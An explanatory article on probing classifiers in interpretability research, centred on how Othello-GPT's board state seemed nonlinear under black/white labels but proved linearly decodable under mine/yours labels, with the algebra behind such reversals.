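# When a failed probe was asking for the wrong variable: negative probing results reversed by changing the target

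## Probes, target variables and the claim that something is not linearly represented

Probing tests what information a neural network's internal activations contain. A researcher records a trained network's activations, the numbers it produces partway through a computation, and trains a much smaller model, the probe, to predict some property of the input from them. If the probe predicts the property well on new inputs, the activations carry information about it. *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), traces the method to work from 2015 on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words). Researchers then applied it to translation systems, sentence encoders and image classifiers.

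Several times, researchers have concluded from a failed linear probe that a network has no linear representation of some state, and later work has found one by training the same kind of probe on a closely related property. The best-known case is a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes could not distinguish black discs from white ones, but they could distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's.

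### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Tokens can be words, pieces of words or moves in a game. At each position the network holds a vector, a list of D numbers called activations, which its layers revise in turn. Activations depend on the input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training.

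Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the vector and leaves the earlier contents in the sum. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

x_mid = x + (the summed outputs of the attention heads)

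x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, a researcher freezes the network, runs many inputs through it and stores the activation vector x from a chosen layer, together with a label for each input. The target variable is the property that the labels record. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they measure the network at many places without influencing it.

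A linear probe computes

softmax(Wx)

where W holds one list of D weights for each class. Multiplying W by x gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. (Alain and Bengio also add a constant to each score.) Training adjusts W to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label less probability. Alain and Bengio point out that for a linear probe this is a convex problem, with no local minima for the training to get stuck in. That is useful to know when a probe fails. If a linear probe does badly after thorough training on enough data, the likely reason is that no good W exists for those labels.

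A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer. The usual form is

softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

Here W₂ produces a set of intermediate values, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ turns the result into class scores. ReLU lets the probe weight one part of the activations differently depending on the values in another part, which a single weighted sum cannot do.

Researchers score a probe by its accuracy on examples held back from its training, but that figure means little alone. Belinkov asks, for example, whether a score of 87.8 is high or low. Researchers can compare the score with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, or with that of a probe on an untrained network, since even random weights preserve much of the input. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the features of the untrained layers cut the probe's error from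 8% to 2%. Researchers can also train the probe on randomised labels that it can only memorise, a check Belinkov credits to Hewitt and Liang (2019). The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity, and nonlinear probes low selectivity.

Researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be. According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues hold that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, add that networks are highly nonlinear, so it would be natural for them to encode some properties nonlinearly. But an expressive probe can learn the task itself. Davies and Khakzar's extreme example is a language model trained to write captions from the output of a frozen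 image encoder. The language model is formally a probe on the encoder, but nobody would credit the encoder with writing the captions. A linear probe makes researchers much less likely to credit a network with what the probe learned, but it detects only what the network encodes linearly.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Another reason many researchers prefer linear probes is that they expect networks to store properties linearly. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents properties of its input as directions in activation space. A direction is a fixed vector d, and the strength of the property in an activation vector is how far that vector extends along d. In word embeddings, for example, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same vector as the step from "man" to "woman".

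Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are represented as directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Known counterexamples to the strong form include language models that place the days of the week on a circle and a type of recurrent network that encodes token position in concentric layers. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that is not represented as a direction does not show that no others are.

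The hypothesis matters in practice because directions are easy to work with. To read a property, a researcher projects the activations onto its direction. To trace where it came from, the researcher can use the fact that the residual stream is a sum: any linear function of the stream splits exactly into one contribution from each attention head, MLP and embedding. And to edit it, adding a multiple of d to the stream should be enough:

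x′ = x + αd

where α sets the size of the change. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post of 2023, wrote that a truly nonlinear representation would have made him notably more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can understand.

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, location in the model, feature and dataset. In their formulation, a feature is linearly represented if some W and b exist such that Wx + b predicts the label y with an average loss below a stated tolerance. Because this definition depends on y, the claim "the board is not linearly represented" is incomplete unless it specifies which labels describe the board. The same activations can pass the test with one set of labels and fail it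 with another without contradiction.

### Present, linearly decodable, used

Reports on probing often conflate three claims: that information is present in the activations, that a linear probe can decode it, and that the network uses it.

Presence is the weakest of these. A property is present if the activations carry any information about it in the technical sense, meaning that knowing them reduces uncertainty about the property. Alain and Bengio illustrate that such information can be hard to use by comparing a photograph of a lion, displayed as a picture, with a hexadecimal dump. The dump contains more information, but a person can easily recognize the lion only in the picture.

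According to the data processing inequality, a layer cannot hold more information about the original image than the layer that feeds it. Alain and Bengio nevertheless found that linear probes were more accurate in deeper layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error on held-out images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The later layers had rearranged the existing information into a form that a weighted sum could pick out. When a linear probe fails, the information may therefore still be fully present, though some early papers that Belinkov quotes took low accuracy as a sign that it was absent.

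A probe can decode information that the network does not use. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a network whose activations divide into two parts, one containing a perfectly readable model of the world and the other supplying all the input to later layers. A probe on the first part would succeed but reveal nothing about how the network reaches its output. They consider this a practical worry because, when activations have many dimensions, some linear map will probably pick out a simple fact that the network never uses. Belinkov describes supporting evidence from his work with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained models on data in which a linguistic property took the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations. To show that a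 network uses a property, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activations during a computation and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

### The target variable as a choice

Alain and Bengio describe the purpose of a probe as asking whether there is any information about factor "____" in this part of the model. The researcher fills in the blank, usually with whatever description of the situation seems obvious.

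Suppose a robot faces either north or south and has a charging dock to one side of it. An observer with a map would label the dock's position "east" or "west", while somebody riding on the robot would say "left" or "right". East is on the robot's right when it faces north and on its left when it faces south, so anyone who knows the heading can translate one label into the other, and both are equally correct. But a network that steers the robot towards the dock has to turn it left or right, so it might well store left and right and never store east and west as such. A researcher who thinks in terms of the map would then be training a probe for a variable that the network does not have to store in that form.

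The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues makes this choice explicit. It uses one function that maps the world to labels and another, the probe, that maps activations to labels, and it requires both to be simple. For the probe, simplicity has a clear meaning, such as being linear. For the first function, outside purely mathematical cases, simple means that a person can readily understand it, which Li and colleagues admit is vague. Labelling pieces as black or white would qualify, and so would labelling them as mine or yours.

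Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They give the example of a hypothetical network that computes gravitational force and contains a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. A researcher probing for distance would call the representation nonlinear, while one thinking of Newton's law, which uses the squared distance, would call it linear.

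### Othello and Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and black moves first. A player must place each disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between it and another of the player's own discs. Every disc enclosed this way flips to the player's colour. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins. A disc may change colour many times in a game, and a move can flip discs several squares away, so recovering the board from a list of moves takes work.

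In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on such lists. It is a transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The version that matters most here was trained on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. Its only task was to predict the next move, and it never received the rules or a picture or description of the board.

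The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot account for this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of the game tree, a network trained on the remaining games still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time. Legality depends on the colours of the discs, so the network may have been computing the state of the board internally.

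To find out, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They included colour because a probe for occupancy alone would have shown little. Discs never leave the board, so whether a square is occupied is already a linear function of the moves played. Colour is harder to compute, but a short program can do it, so they considered the three-way labelling a natural target. It was also the labelling that anyone looking at a board would choose.

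### What counts as a reversal

A reversal starts when researchers publish a claim that a linear probe failed or that a representation is not linear. Someone then trains a linear probe on a different target that describes the same kind of state, and it succeeds. Success with a more powerful probe on the old target would not qualify, because it does not contradict the claim about linearity. Success on an unrelated property of the same network would not qualify either.

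The evidence that the target made the difference is strongest when both probes are trained on the same network, as they were with Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues wrote that any internal representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form". Nanda and colleagues found a linear one by relabelling the squares, using the weights that Li's group had released. The two groups trained their probes differently, but the network was the same. When the later study uses another network, the new target may still explain the success, but so may a different architecture or different training data. The later episodes, in chess, truth judgements, syntax and numbers, differ in how closely the networks match.

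## How a linear probe misses a variable whose sign depends on context

If you know whose turn it is, you can convert "black or white" into "mine or yours" and back. Even so, a linear probe can read one of them perfectly and the other no better than chance, for reasons a short calculation makes clear.

### Colour as a product of two variables

Take one occupied square. Let m = +1 if its disc belongs to the player about to move and m = −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s = +1 if black is about to move and s = −1 if white is. Finally, let c = +1 for a black disc and c = −1 for a white one. Then

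c = s · m

because the mover's discs are black on black's turn and white on white's. Suppose the network stores m and s along two separate directions, w and u, so that its activation vector is

h = μ + m·w + s·u

where μ is an average that depends on neither. Four cases are possible:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | m | s | Colour c | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | Black (+1) | μ + w + u |
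| Black | Yours | −1 | +1 | White (−1) | μ − w + u |
| White | Mine | +1 | −1 | White (−1) | μ + w − u |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | Black (+1) | μ − w − u |

In a plot of m against s, the black discs are in two opposite corners of a square and the white discs are in the other two. This is the exclusive or (XOR) pattern, in which a disc is white when exactly one of m and s is negative. No straight line separates the black corners from the white ones, so no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly.

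The probe's actual result is worse than that. Suppose m and s are balanced and independent, so that the four cases are equally common. The two black activations, μ + w + u and μ − w − u, average to μ, and so do the two white ones. The covariances, which measure whether two quantities rise and fall together, are also zero. Writing E for an average over positions,

Cov(c, m) = E[s·m·m] = E[s] = 0

Cov(c, s) = E[s·m·s] = E[m] = 0

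*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing chosen concepts from a network's representations, proves that if every class has the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a probe that ignores the activations. This holds for every convex loss, including cross-entropy. Because a convex loss curves upwards, the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average score. For a linear probe, that average score is the score of the average activation. If all classes share one average activation, the probe can therefore do no better than if every example had that activation, in which case its prediction would be constant.

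Logistic regression, the two-class linear probe trained with cross-entropy, therefore has its optimum at zero weights, and more data or longer training will not help. Probes that skip training and subtract one class's average activation from the other's do no better, since here the subtraction gives the zero vector. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which studies how language models represent true and false statements, connects that method to the same theorem. The theorem also has a converse for cross-entropy: if zero weights are optimal, the class averages must be equal. So when a linear probe fails completely, we learn that the class averages are equal, but very little about what the activations contain. In this example m and s together determine the colour with certainty, but the sign flip makes it what Nanda called "a pathological example for linear probes".

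### Lowest loss and highest accuracy

The theorem does not limit accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A single threshold can classify three of the four cases correctly, for example by predicting black only when m and s are both +1. If the four cases are equally common, that rule is right 75% of the time.

Cross-entropy training does not favour the rule, because it penalises confident mistakes. Let the probe's score for black be k(m + s − 1), where a larger k means more confidence. At k = 0 the probe gives both colours a probability of one half, and its average loss is 0.69. At k = 1 it classifies three of the four cases correctly, but it gives the correct colour in the fourth so little probability that the average loss rises to 1.00, so training would push k back towards zero.

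With finite data, the fitted weights end up slightly off zero, and the probe's predictions then depend on chance patterns in the sample. Commenters on the post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* worked through a case in which accuracy fell below 50%. The data were about 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and as many negated ones, and the network had over 5,000 activations per token. Because the full dataset was balanced, if statements mentioning India happened to be mostly true in the training portion, they had to be mostly false in the held-out portion. A probe that learned such a pattern was then systematically wrong on the held-out statements. One commenter also pointed out that a probe can reach about 75% on an XOR by computing only an OR, since the two agree in three of the four cases. A score of 75% on such a target is therefore weak evidence that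 the network represents the XOR itself.

### The accuracy to expect on Othello

The same reasoning predicts roughly what a linear probe should score when it has to label Othello squares as black, white or empty. After t moves the board holds 4 + t discs. Othello-GPT receives up to 59 moves, and over the positions after moves 1 to 59 the average is 34 discs on 64 squares, so about 53% of squares are occupied and 47% are empty. Occupancy is linear in the moves, so suppose a probe identifies every empty square but tosses a coin for the colour of every disc. Its expected accuracy is then

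47% + ½ × 53% = 73.5%

This figure is calculated from the rules of the game, not measured. It is close to the 75% or so at which Nanda and colleagues' linear colour probes stopped improving. A probe that applied the three-of-four rule to every disc would have reached 47% + ¾ × 53%, or about 87%, so there is no sign that the probes learned that rule.

The disc count also resolves a discrepancy in the paper by Li and colleagues. When discussing error rates, the main text gives 52.95% for always guessing "empty", but a footnote gives that guess an error rate of 47%. About 53% of squares are occupied, so always guessing "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time. The 52.95% must therefore be the error rate and the 47% the accuracy.

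Measured accuracies lie a little above 73.5%, and one reason is that m is not quite balanced. Each move adds a disc of the mover's colour and flips at least one more, so the player who has just moved tends to be ahead on discs. After the first move of a game, black has four discs and white has one, and it is white's turn. From white's point of view, four of the five discs are "yours". If s is still balanced and independent of m, the covariance of colour with the turn is

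Cov(c, s) = E[m]

which is no longer zero. The probe can now use the turn alone, guessing that a disc has the colour of whoever just moved. If that is right for 53% of discs, expected accuracy rises to about 75%. The balance can also differ from square to square, and the probe has separate weights for each square. Li and colleagues' own linear probes reached almost 80% at best, which would require the right guess on about 62% of discs, or some further linear trace of colour.

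Such a trace could arise even if the network doesn't use colour. One contributor to the XOR discussion suggested that a network computes a feature slightly differently depending on which other features are present, for instance because the same attention heads carry both features and have less capacity for each. In many dimensions, such a small but systematic difference would be enough for a probe to beat chance on the XOR of the two features. Nobody in the discussion tested this on Othello-GPT, so it remains a conjecture for that network, whereas the imbalance in m follows from the rules.

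### Two terms instead of one

Othello is a special case in which colour has no direction of its own. In general a network may hold a variable c in two ways at once, one independent of a context variable s and one that changes sign with it:

h = μ + a·c·v + b·(s·c)·w + s·u

Here c and s are each +1 or −1, and the fixed directions v, w and u are, for simplicity, perpendicular unit vectors. The coefficient a is how strongly the network stores c itself, and b is how strongly it stores the product s·c. The last term records the context. Setting a = 0 gives the Othello example, since s·c = m.

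The direction that a linear probe for c learns depends on the contexts in its training data. When s is always +1, the part of h that varies with c is c·(a·v + b·w), and when s is always −1, it is c·(a·v − b·w). If both contexts are equally common, the b terms cancel in the covariance between h and c, leaving only a·v.

| Training data | Direction found if a = 0 | Direction found if a and b are both nonzero |
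|---|---|---|
| s = +1 only | w | a·v + b·w |
| s = −1 only | −w | a·v − b·w |
| Both, balanced | None | v |

The table leaves out differences of scale, and noise in real activations would tilt the directions somewhat.

A probe trained in one context and tested in the other picks up a signal of size

(a·v + b·w) · (a·v − b·w) = a² − b²

When a = 0 this is −b², so the probe is as reliable as before but its answers are reversed. When a = b it is zero, and the probe drops to chance. When a is much larger than b, the probe transfers well and its user may never notice the second term. If u is not perpendicular to the probe's direction, the context term s·u also makes the right threshold differ between contexts, even where the direction is sound.

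Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) use an equation of this form in *Truth is Universal* to describe how language models represent true and false statements. Their c is whether a statement is true, and s is its polarity (affirmative or negated). The vector a·v is the general truth direction, and b·w is the polarity-sensitive one. They compute the average μ separately for each dataset, and since each dataset has only one polarity, the averages absorb the s·u term. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum of the two directions, which explains why earlier truth probes failed on negated sentences.

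The XOR post drew an alarming conclusion from the same algebra. If networks represent the XOR of any two features, then a researcher cannot find a good direction for truth from training data that are all about geography, for example, because the probe will mix in the XOR of truth and geography. The researcher would have to vary every feature that the network represents. A commenter objected that the mixing matters much less if basic features are stored more strongly than their XORs (a larger than b, in the notation here), and thought it clearly false that the two are stored equally strongly. The algebra supports the objection when a is larger than b. At b = a/2, for example, the signal after the change of context is still three quarters of its size at b = 0. But the algebra does not guarantee that a is larger, and in Othello-GPT b dominates for colour.

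### Three ways to recover the variable

If s is known for each example, the most direct remedy is to multiply each label by s and train a single linear probe for s·c. The covariance of the new label with the activations is b·w, so the probe finds w. For Othello, Nanda and colleagues treat black as "mine" at odd timesteps and white as "mine" at even ones. That rule assumes the players alternate strictly, and Nanda left out games in which a player had to pass. The new probe is still linear, so it is no more powerful than the original.

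Another option is to train a separate probe in each context. Nanda did this before he tried relabelling. He trained one linear probe on odd moves and one on even moves, both with the original labels of black, white and empty. For each square, he subtracted the weights for white from the weights for black to get a direction. The two probes' directions were nearly negations of each other, which matches the table for a = 0, and each probe worked well on the other player's moves once he flipped its output. He wrote that, in hindsight, a single probe with flipped labels would have been cleaner.

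Separate probes require more data, but they recover both terms of the equation. Adding the two directions gives 2a·v, and subtracting them gives 2b·w. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses this construction on a small language model. The experimenters write each fact in four forms (affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, negated and false) and average the activations for each form. Subtracting the false average from the true average gives one truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones. The sum of these two directions points along the general direction, and their difference points along the polarity-sensitive one.

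Splitting the data by context also exposes information that looks absent from the pooled data. This is a problem for people who edit embeddings to hide an attribute such as gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) argues that someone who knows a second variable may be able to recover the attribute even if the embedding alone contains no information about it. Likewise, when the Othello variables are balanced, m gives no information about colour on its own but identifies it exactly when combined with s.

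The remaining remedy is to let the probe multiply. A probe with one hidden layer can compute the product of two variables that are each +1 or −1 with four ReLU units:

s·m = ½ [ReLU(s + m) + ReLU(−s − m) − ReLU(s − m) − ReLU(m − s)]

If s and m agree, one of the first two terms equals 2 and the others are zero, so the result is +1. If they differ, one of the last two equals 2 and the result is −1. Nanda speculated that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had learned something like this, combining "I am playing white" with "this square has my colour". A probe could easily find whose turn it is if the network marks odd and even positions differently, and Nanda suggested looking for the turn in the difference between the average position embeddings of even and odd moves.

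A linear probe can get around the problem if it has enough classes. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) considers data in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, where no linear two-class probe learns anything about the label. A softmax probe with four classes can identify the quadrant, using weight vectors that point towards the four corners, and the quadrant determines the label. On Othello, the four classes would be the combinations of whose turn it is and who owns the disc, and merging them into two colours would supply the nonlinearity.

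A researcher must guess which variable is the context before relabeling or splitting the data. A nonlinear probe can work without this guess if the activations also contain s. Its success indicates that the information is in the activations, which makes it worthwhile to search for a context variable, but does not show which variables the probe combined.

The remedies can also help when an ordinary linear probe already works. When a and b are both nonzero, the pooled probe uses only the a·v term and misses the signal along w, so Bürger and colleagues suggest that a nonlinear classifier using both of their truth directions might be more accurate than their own method, which relies on the general direction.

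### Wrong scale and wrong parts

A target can also fail because it uses the wrong scale or power of the stored quantity. In the gravity example, the network stores squared distance and the researcher probes for distance. No context reverses the sign, so splitting the data by context does not help. This kind of failure is usually mild. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear probe reading the squared distance can still account for about 94% of the variation in distance, and its errors follow a smooth curve. But if the quantity is spread evenly between −1 and 1, it has zero covariance with its square, and a linear probe that can read only the quantity cannot predict the square at all. The remedy is to transform the labels, as researchers did when they probed language models for squared distances in parse trees.

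This mismatch is easy to overlook when the probe is a classifier. A positive distance is above 0.5 exactly when its square is above 0.25, so a two-way classifier scores equally well whether the network stores the distance or its square. Only a probe that predicts the value itself, or sorts it into several ranges, can show the difference.

Alternatively, the network may divide the state into different parts than the researcher expects. Suppose a network stores the time of day as the positions of two clock hands, one going round once a day and the other once an hour, and a researcher probes for the number of minutes since midnight. A weighted sum of the first hand's horizontal and vertical coordinates can account for about 61% of the variation in that number, and the second hand adds almost nothing. The probe does worst around midnight, where the number jumps from 1,439 to 0 while the first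 hand barely moves. Rescaling the minutes or changing their sign doesn't fix this. The researcher has to replace the single target with four, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of each hand, and linear probes then succeed on all of them.

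## Othello-GPT: from a nonlinear board to a linear one

### The colour probes of 2022

Li and colleagues trained their colour probes on activations from each of Othello-GPT's eight layers, using 80% of the stored examples and testing on the rest. Besides the network trained on random games, they probed one trained on about 140,000 championship games, less a fifth held back for validation, and one whose weights were still random. These are their error rates, in per cent of squares:

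| After layer | Linear, random weights | Linear, championship games | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, random weights | Nonlinear, championship games | Nonlinear, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
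| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probe's lowest error was 20.4%, after the third layer, only about seven percentage points below the error for random weights at the same depth. The probe on the random network was probably detecting little more than which squares had been played on, since that information alone would give an error of about 26.5%. Training on 20 million games had added surprisingly little that a linear probe for colour could use.

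The nonlinear probe's error fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer. When Othello-GPT had random weights, the nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear one, so it was not simply computing the board from traces of the moves. Training had apparently added something to the activations that the probe needed.

Li and colleagues stated their conclusion twice, with different strength. When discussing linear probes, they wrote that if the network represented the board at all, the representation "does not have a simple linear form". At the end of the paper, they wrote that it "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". Both statements assume that a board is described by whether each square is black, white or empty.

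The stronger wording had some support. When the group edited the activations using the nonlinear probe, the network changed its moves to suit the edited board. Nanda considered this moderate evidence that the network used a nonlinear code. But he thought the network might instead store some simpler features linearly, with the probe computing the colours from them. He leaned towards this second explanation but thought either could turn out to be right.

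Nanda reports second-hand that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had already predicted, on record, that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had expected the representation itself to be nonlinear. Nanda learned of their discussion only after his own experiments.

### A neuron that responded to both colours

Nanda found the new target by studying what individual parts of the network responded to, not by trying out other labels. The work took him about 20 hours over a weekend.

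He took the first 30 moves of a game and made a copy that differed only in the last move. The change turned one square, C0 in his notation, from a legal next move into an illegal one. He then ran the network on both versions and copied activations from the first run into the second, to see which of them would restore the network's score for C0. A single neuron, number 1393 in layer 5, restored about 75% of the difference by itself. (Nanda numbers layers from zero, so this is the sixth layer.)

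To find out what the neuron detected, Nanda looked at the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, where it was most active. Some had a black disc on D1 and a white disc on E2, and others had the reverse. Within a game the neuron fired on alternate moves, which were odd-numbered in some games and even-numbered in others. He then reversed all the colours on every second move and averaged the positions. The average showed that the neuron responded when D1 and E2 held discs of opposite colours, and that which colour had to be on which square depended on whose turn it was.

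The rules of Othello explain why. C0, D1 and E2 are consecutive squares on a diagonal. A player can move to C0 if D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the player's own, because the new disc then encloses the one on D1. That means white on D1 and black on E2 when black is to move, and the reverse when white is to move. Describing the neuron by colour therefore takes two rules that alternate every turn, while describing it by ownership takes only one, which Nanda later read as "C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine".

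"Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based", he wrote in his notes. He had earlier seen attention heads that looked only at every second move, but hadn't recognised what this meant. At first he thought of the variable as the next player's colour versus the previous player's colour. Olah pointed out to him that "mine" and "theirs" was the clearer description.

Nanda tested the idea at once by training separate probes for odd and even moves on the residual stream after layer 6, which seemed easier to program than relabelling the whole board. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own half of the moves. The probes also worked on each other's moves once he flipped the output, though less accurately in the corners. This counted against the possibility that the model used two unrelated codes, one for each player. Without retraining, the probes also worked well on activations from layer 4,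 and less well on those from layers 3 and 7.

### Accuracy layer by layer

In the paper that followed, Nanda and colleagues, Wattenberg among them, replaced the two probes with a single one per layer and labelled each square mine, yours or empty. They used 3.5 million games for training, although the probes stopped improving after about 100,000 training samples, and tested them on 1,000 further games. They also trained linear and nonlinear probes on the old colour labels. The paper gives these accuracies, in per cent, where x⁰ is the start of the residual stream:

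| Position in the stream | Linear, random weights | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰ | 37 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| x¹ | 35.1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| x² | 33.9 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| x³ | 35.5 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| x⁴ | 34.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| x⁵ | 34.7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| x⁶ | 34.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
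| x⁷ | 34.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

For comparison, always choosing the most frequent colour for a given square at a given move scores 61.8%.

The figures in the last column probably belong one row further down. At x⁰ the activations do not yet include information from earlier moves, so a probe could hardly recover 90.9% of the board from them. A probe that correctly labels 90.9% of squares as mine, yours or empty must also be right at least that often about whether a square is empty. But when Nanda and colleagues tested emptiness separately, their probe scored only 76.8% before the first attention heads and 98.9% just after them. The side-relative figures therefore seem to start after the first layer, while the colour figures start before it.

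Moving them doesn't change the result. At every depth where the two can be compared, the linear probe for ownership is still more accurate than the nonlinear probe for colour, despite being the simpler classifier. After the first layer, for example, the linear probe scores 90.9% and the nonlinear probe 88.6%.

These percentages understate the difference between the two targets because empty squares are easy to classify. If a probe recognises every empty square, 75% overall accuracy means it gets only about 53% of discs right. Overall accuracy of 90.9% means about 83% of discs, and 99.6% means more than 99%.

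Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could also detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Few discs flip on any one move, so they scored these probes by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of flips detected. F1 rose from about 75 to a peak of 97 (out of 100). They had not expected the network to encode flips, because it computes every position in parallel and so cannot build up the board by applying one set of flips after another.

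### A separately trained network

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer networks on random games and compared the same two targets. Their linear probes scored between 74.9% and 75.8% for colour. For ownership, the probes scored 90.8% after the first layer, 94.8% after the second, 97.1% after the third and 99.5% from the sixth onwards. If the side-relative column above starts after the first layer, its figures are within 0.1 points of these at each layer, which is another reason to think it starts there.

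Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks, with as few as one layer and one attention head. The smallest predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the larger ones. It too had a linear code for ownership. A probe on the first layer was about as accurate in a one-layer network as in networks with four or eight layers, so its accuracy doesn't depend on having later layers that use the code. Unlike the deeper networks, the one-layer network did not appear to use the code to predict moves.

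Attention heads may help explain how the code arises so early. In the eight-layer network, Hazineh and colleagues found heads that attend only to moves made by the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's moves. By their count, these two kinds make up about 62% of the attention heads in the first layer and nearly all of them in the third and fourth. These heads give the network a record of which discs the current player placed and which the opponent placed. That record doesn't show who owns each disc now, because later moves may have flipped it, which may be why accuracy keeps rising through the middle layers. Nanda and colleagues found the same kinds of heads in the original network.

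### Where the papers disagree

The three groups agree about the contrast between the targets but not about some of the numbers around it.

| | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Original | Original | Trained separately |
| Linear probe, colour, after one or more layers | 76.9–79.6% | 74.4–75.0% | 74.9–75.8% |
| Linear probe, ownership | Not tested | 90.9–99.6% | 90.8–99.5% |
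| Linear probe, random weights | 71.1–73.3% | 33.9–37% | Not reported |

The gap in the colour row is odd, because the first two groups probed the same weights. Nanda mentions one difference in method. For his blog post he left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the network behaved strangely, and he believed that Li's group had included them. Even if the later paper kept to this practice, the difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If a linear probe named every colour correctly in those ten positions and guessed everywhere else, its average over the whole game would rise by about 4.5 points, roughly the gap between the best results, 79.6% and 75.0%. But a linear colour probe is very unlikely to be perfect at the end of a game, when the board is full of discs and even the side-relative probes lose accuracy.

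The groups also divided their data differently. Nanda and colleagues tested on separate games, while Li and colleagues split individual examples at random, so positions from one game could end up in both the training and the test data. Neighbouring positions share most of their discs, so a probe could benefit from having trained on them. But the probe on random weights would have had the same advantage in Li's experiment, and it did no better than a probe given only which squares are occupied. Neither difference explains the gap convincingly. Settling the matter would require running both training recipes on the same positions.

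The disagreement about random weights is much larger, and the lower figures are hard to believe as accuracies. Always answering "empty" would score 47%, so a properly trained probe should not score 35%. One guess is that the entries are error rates. An error of 37% at x⁰ would mean an accuracy of 63%, close to the 62.2% that the colour probe reached on the trained network's embeddings. Another is that the probe was choosing at random among three labels, which would give 33%.

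So neither of the later papers has a trustworthy random-network baseline for the side-relative target, but Li's results provide an indirect one. If ownership were easy to read from a random network, a nonlinear probe could probably have combined it with whose turn it was to recover colour, but Li's nonlinear probe never got above 74.6% on random weights. The ownership code therefore seems to come from training.

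### What the new target overturned

The colour measurement held up when Nanda and colleagues repeated it on the original weights and Hazineh and colleagues repeated it on a new network. In both cases, linear probes for black and white did slightly worse than Li's had. The nonlinear probe's success and the claim that Othello-GPT computes the state of the board also still hold. Nanda and colleagues write that their results "do not contradict" the earlier ones.

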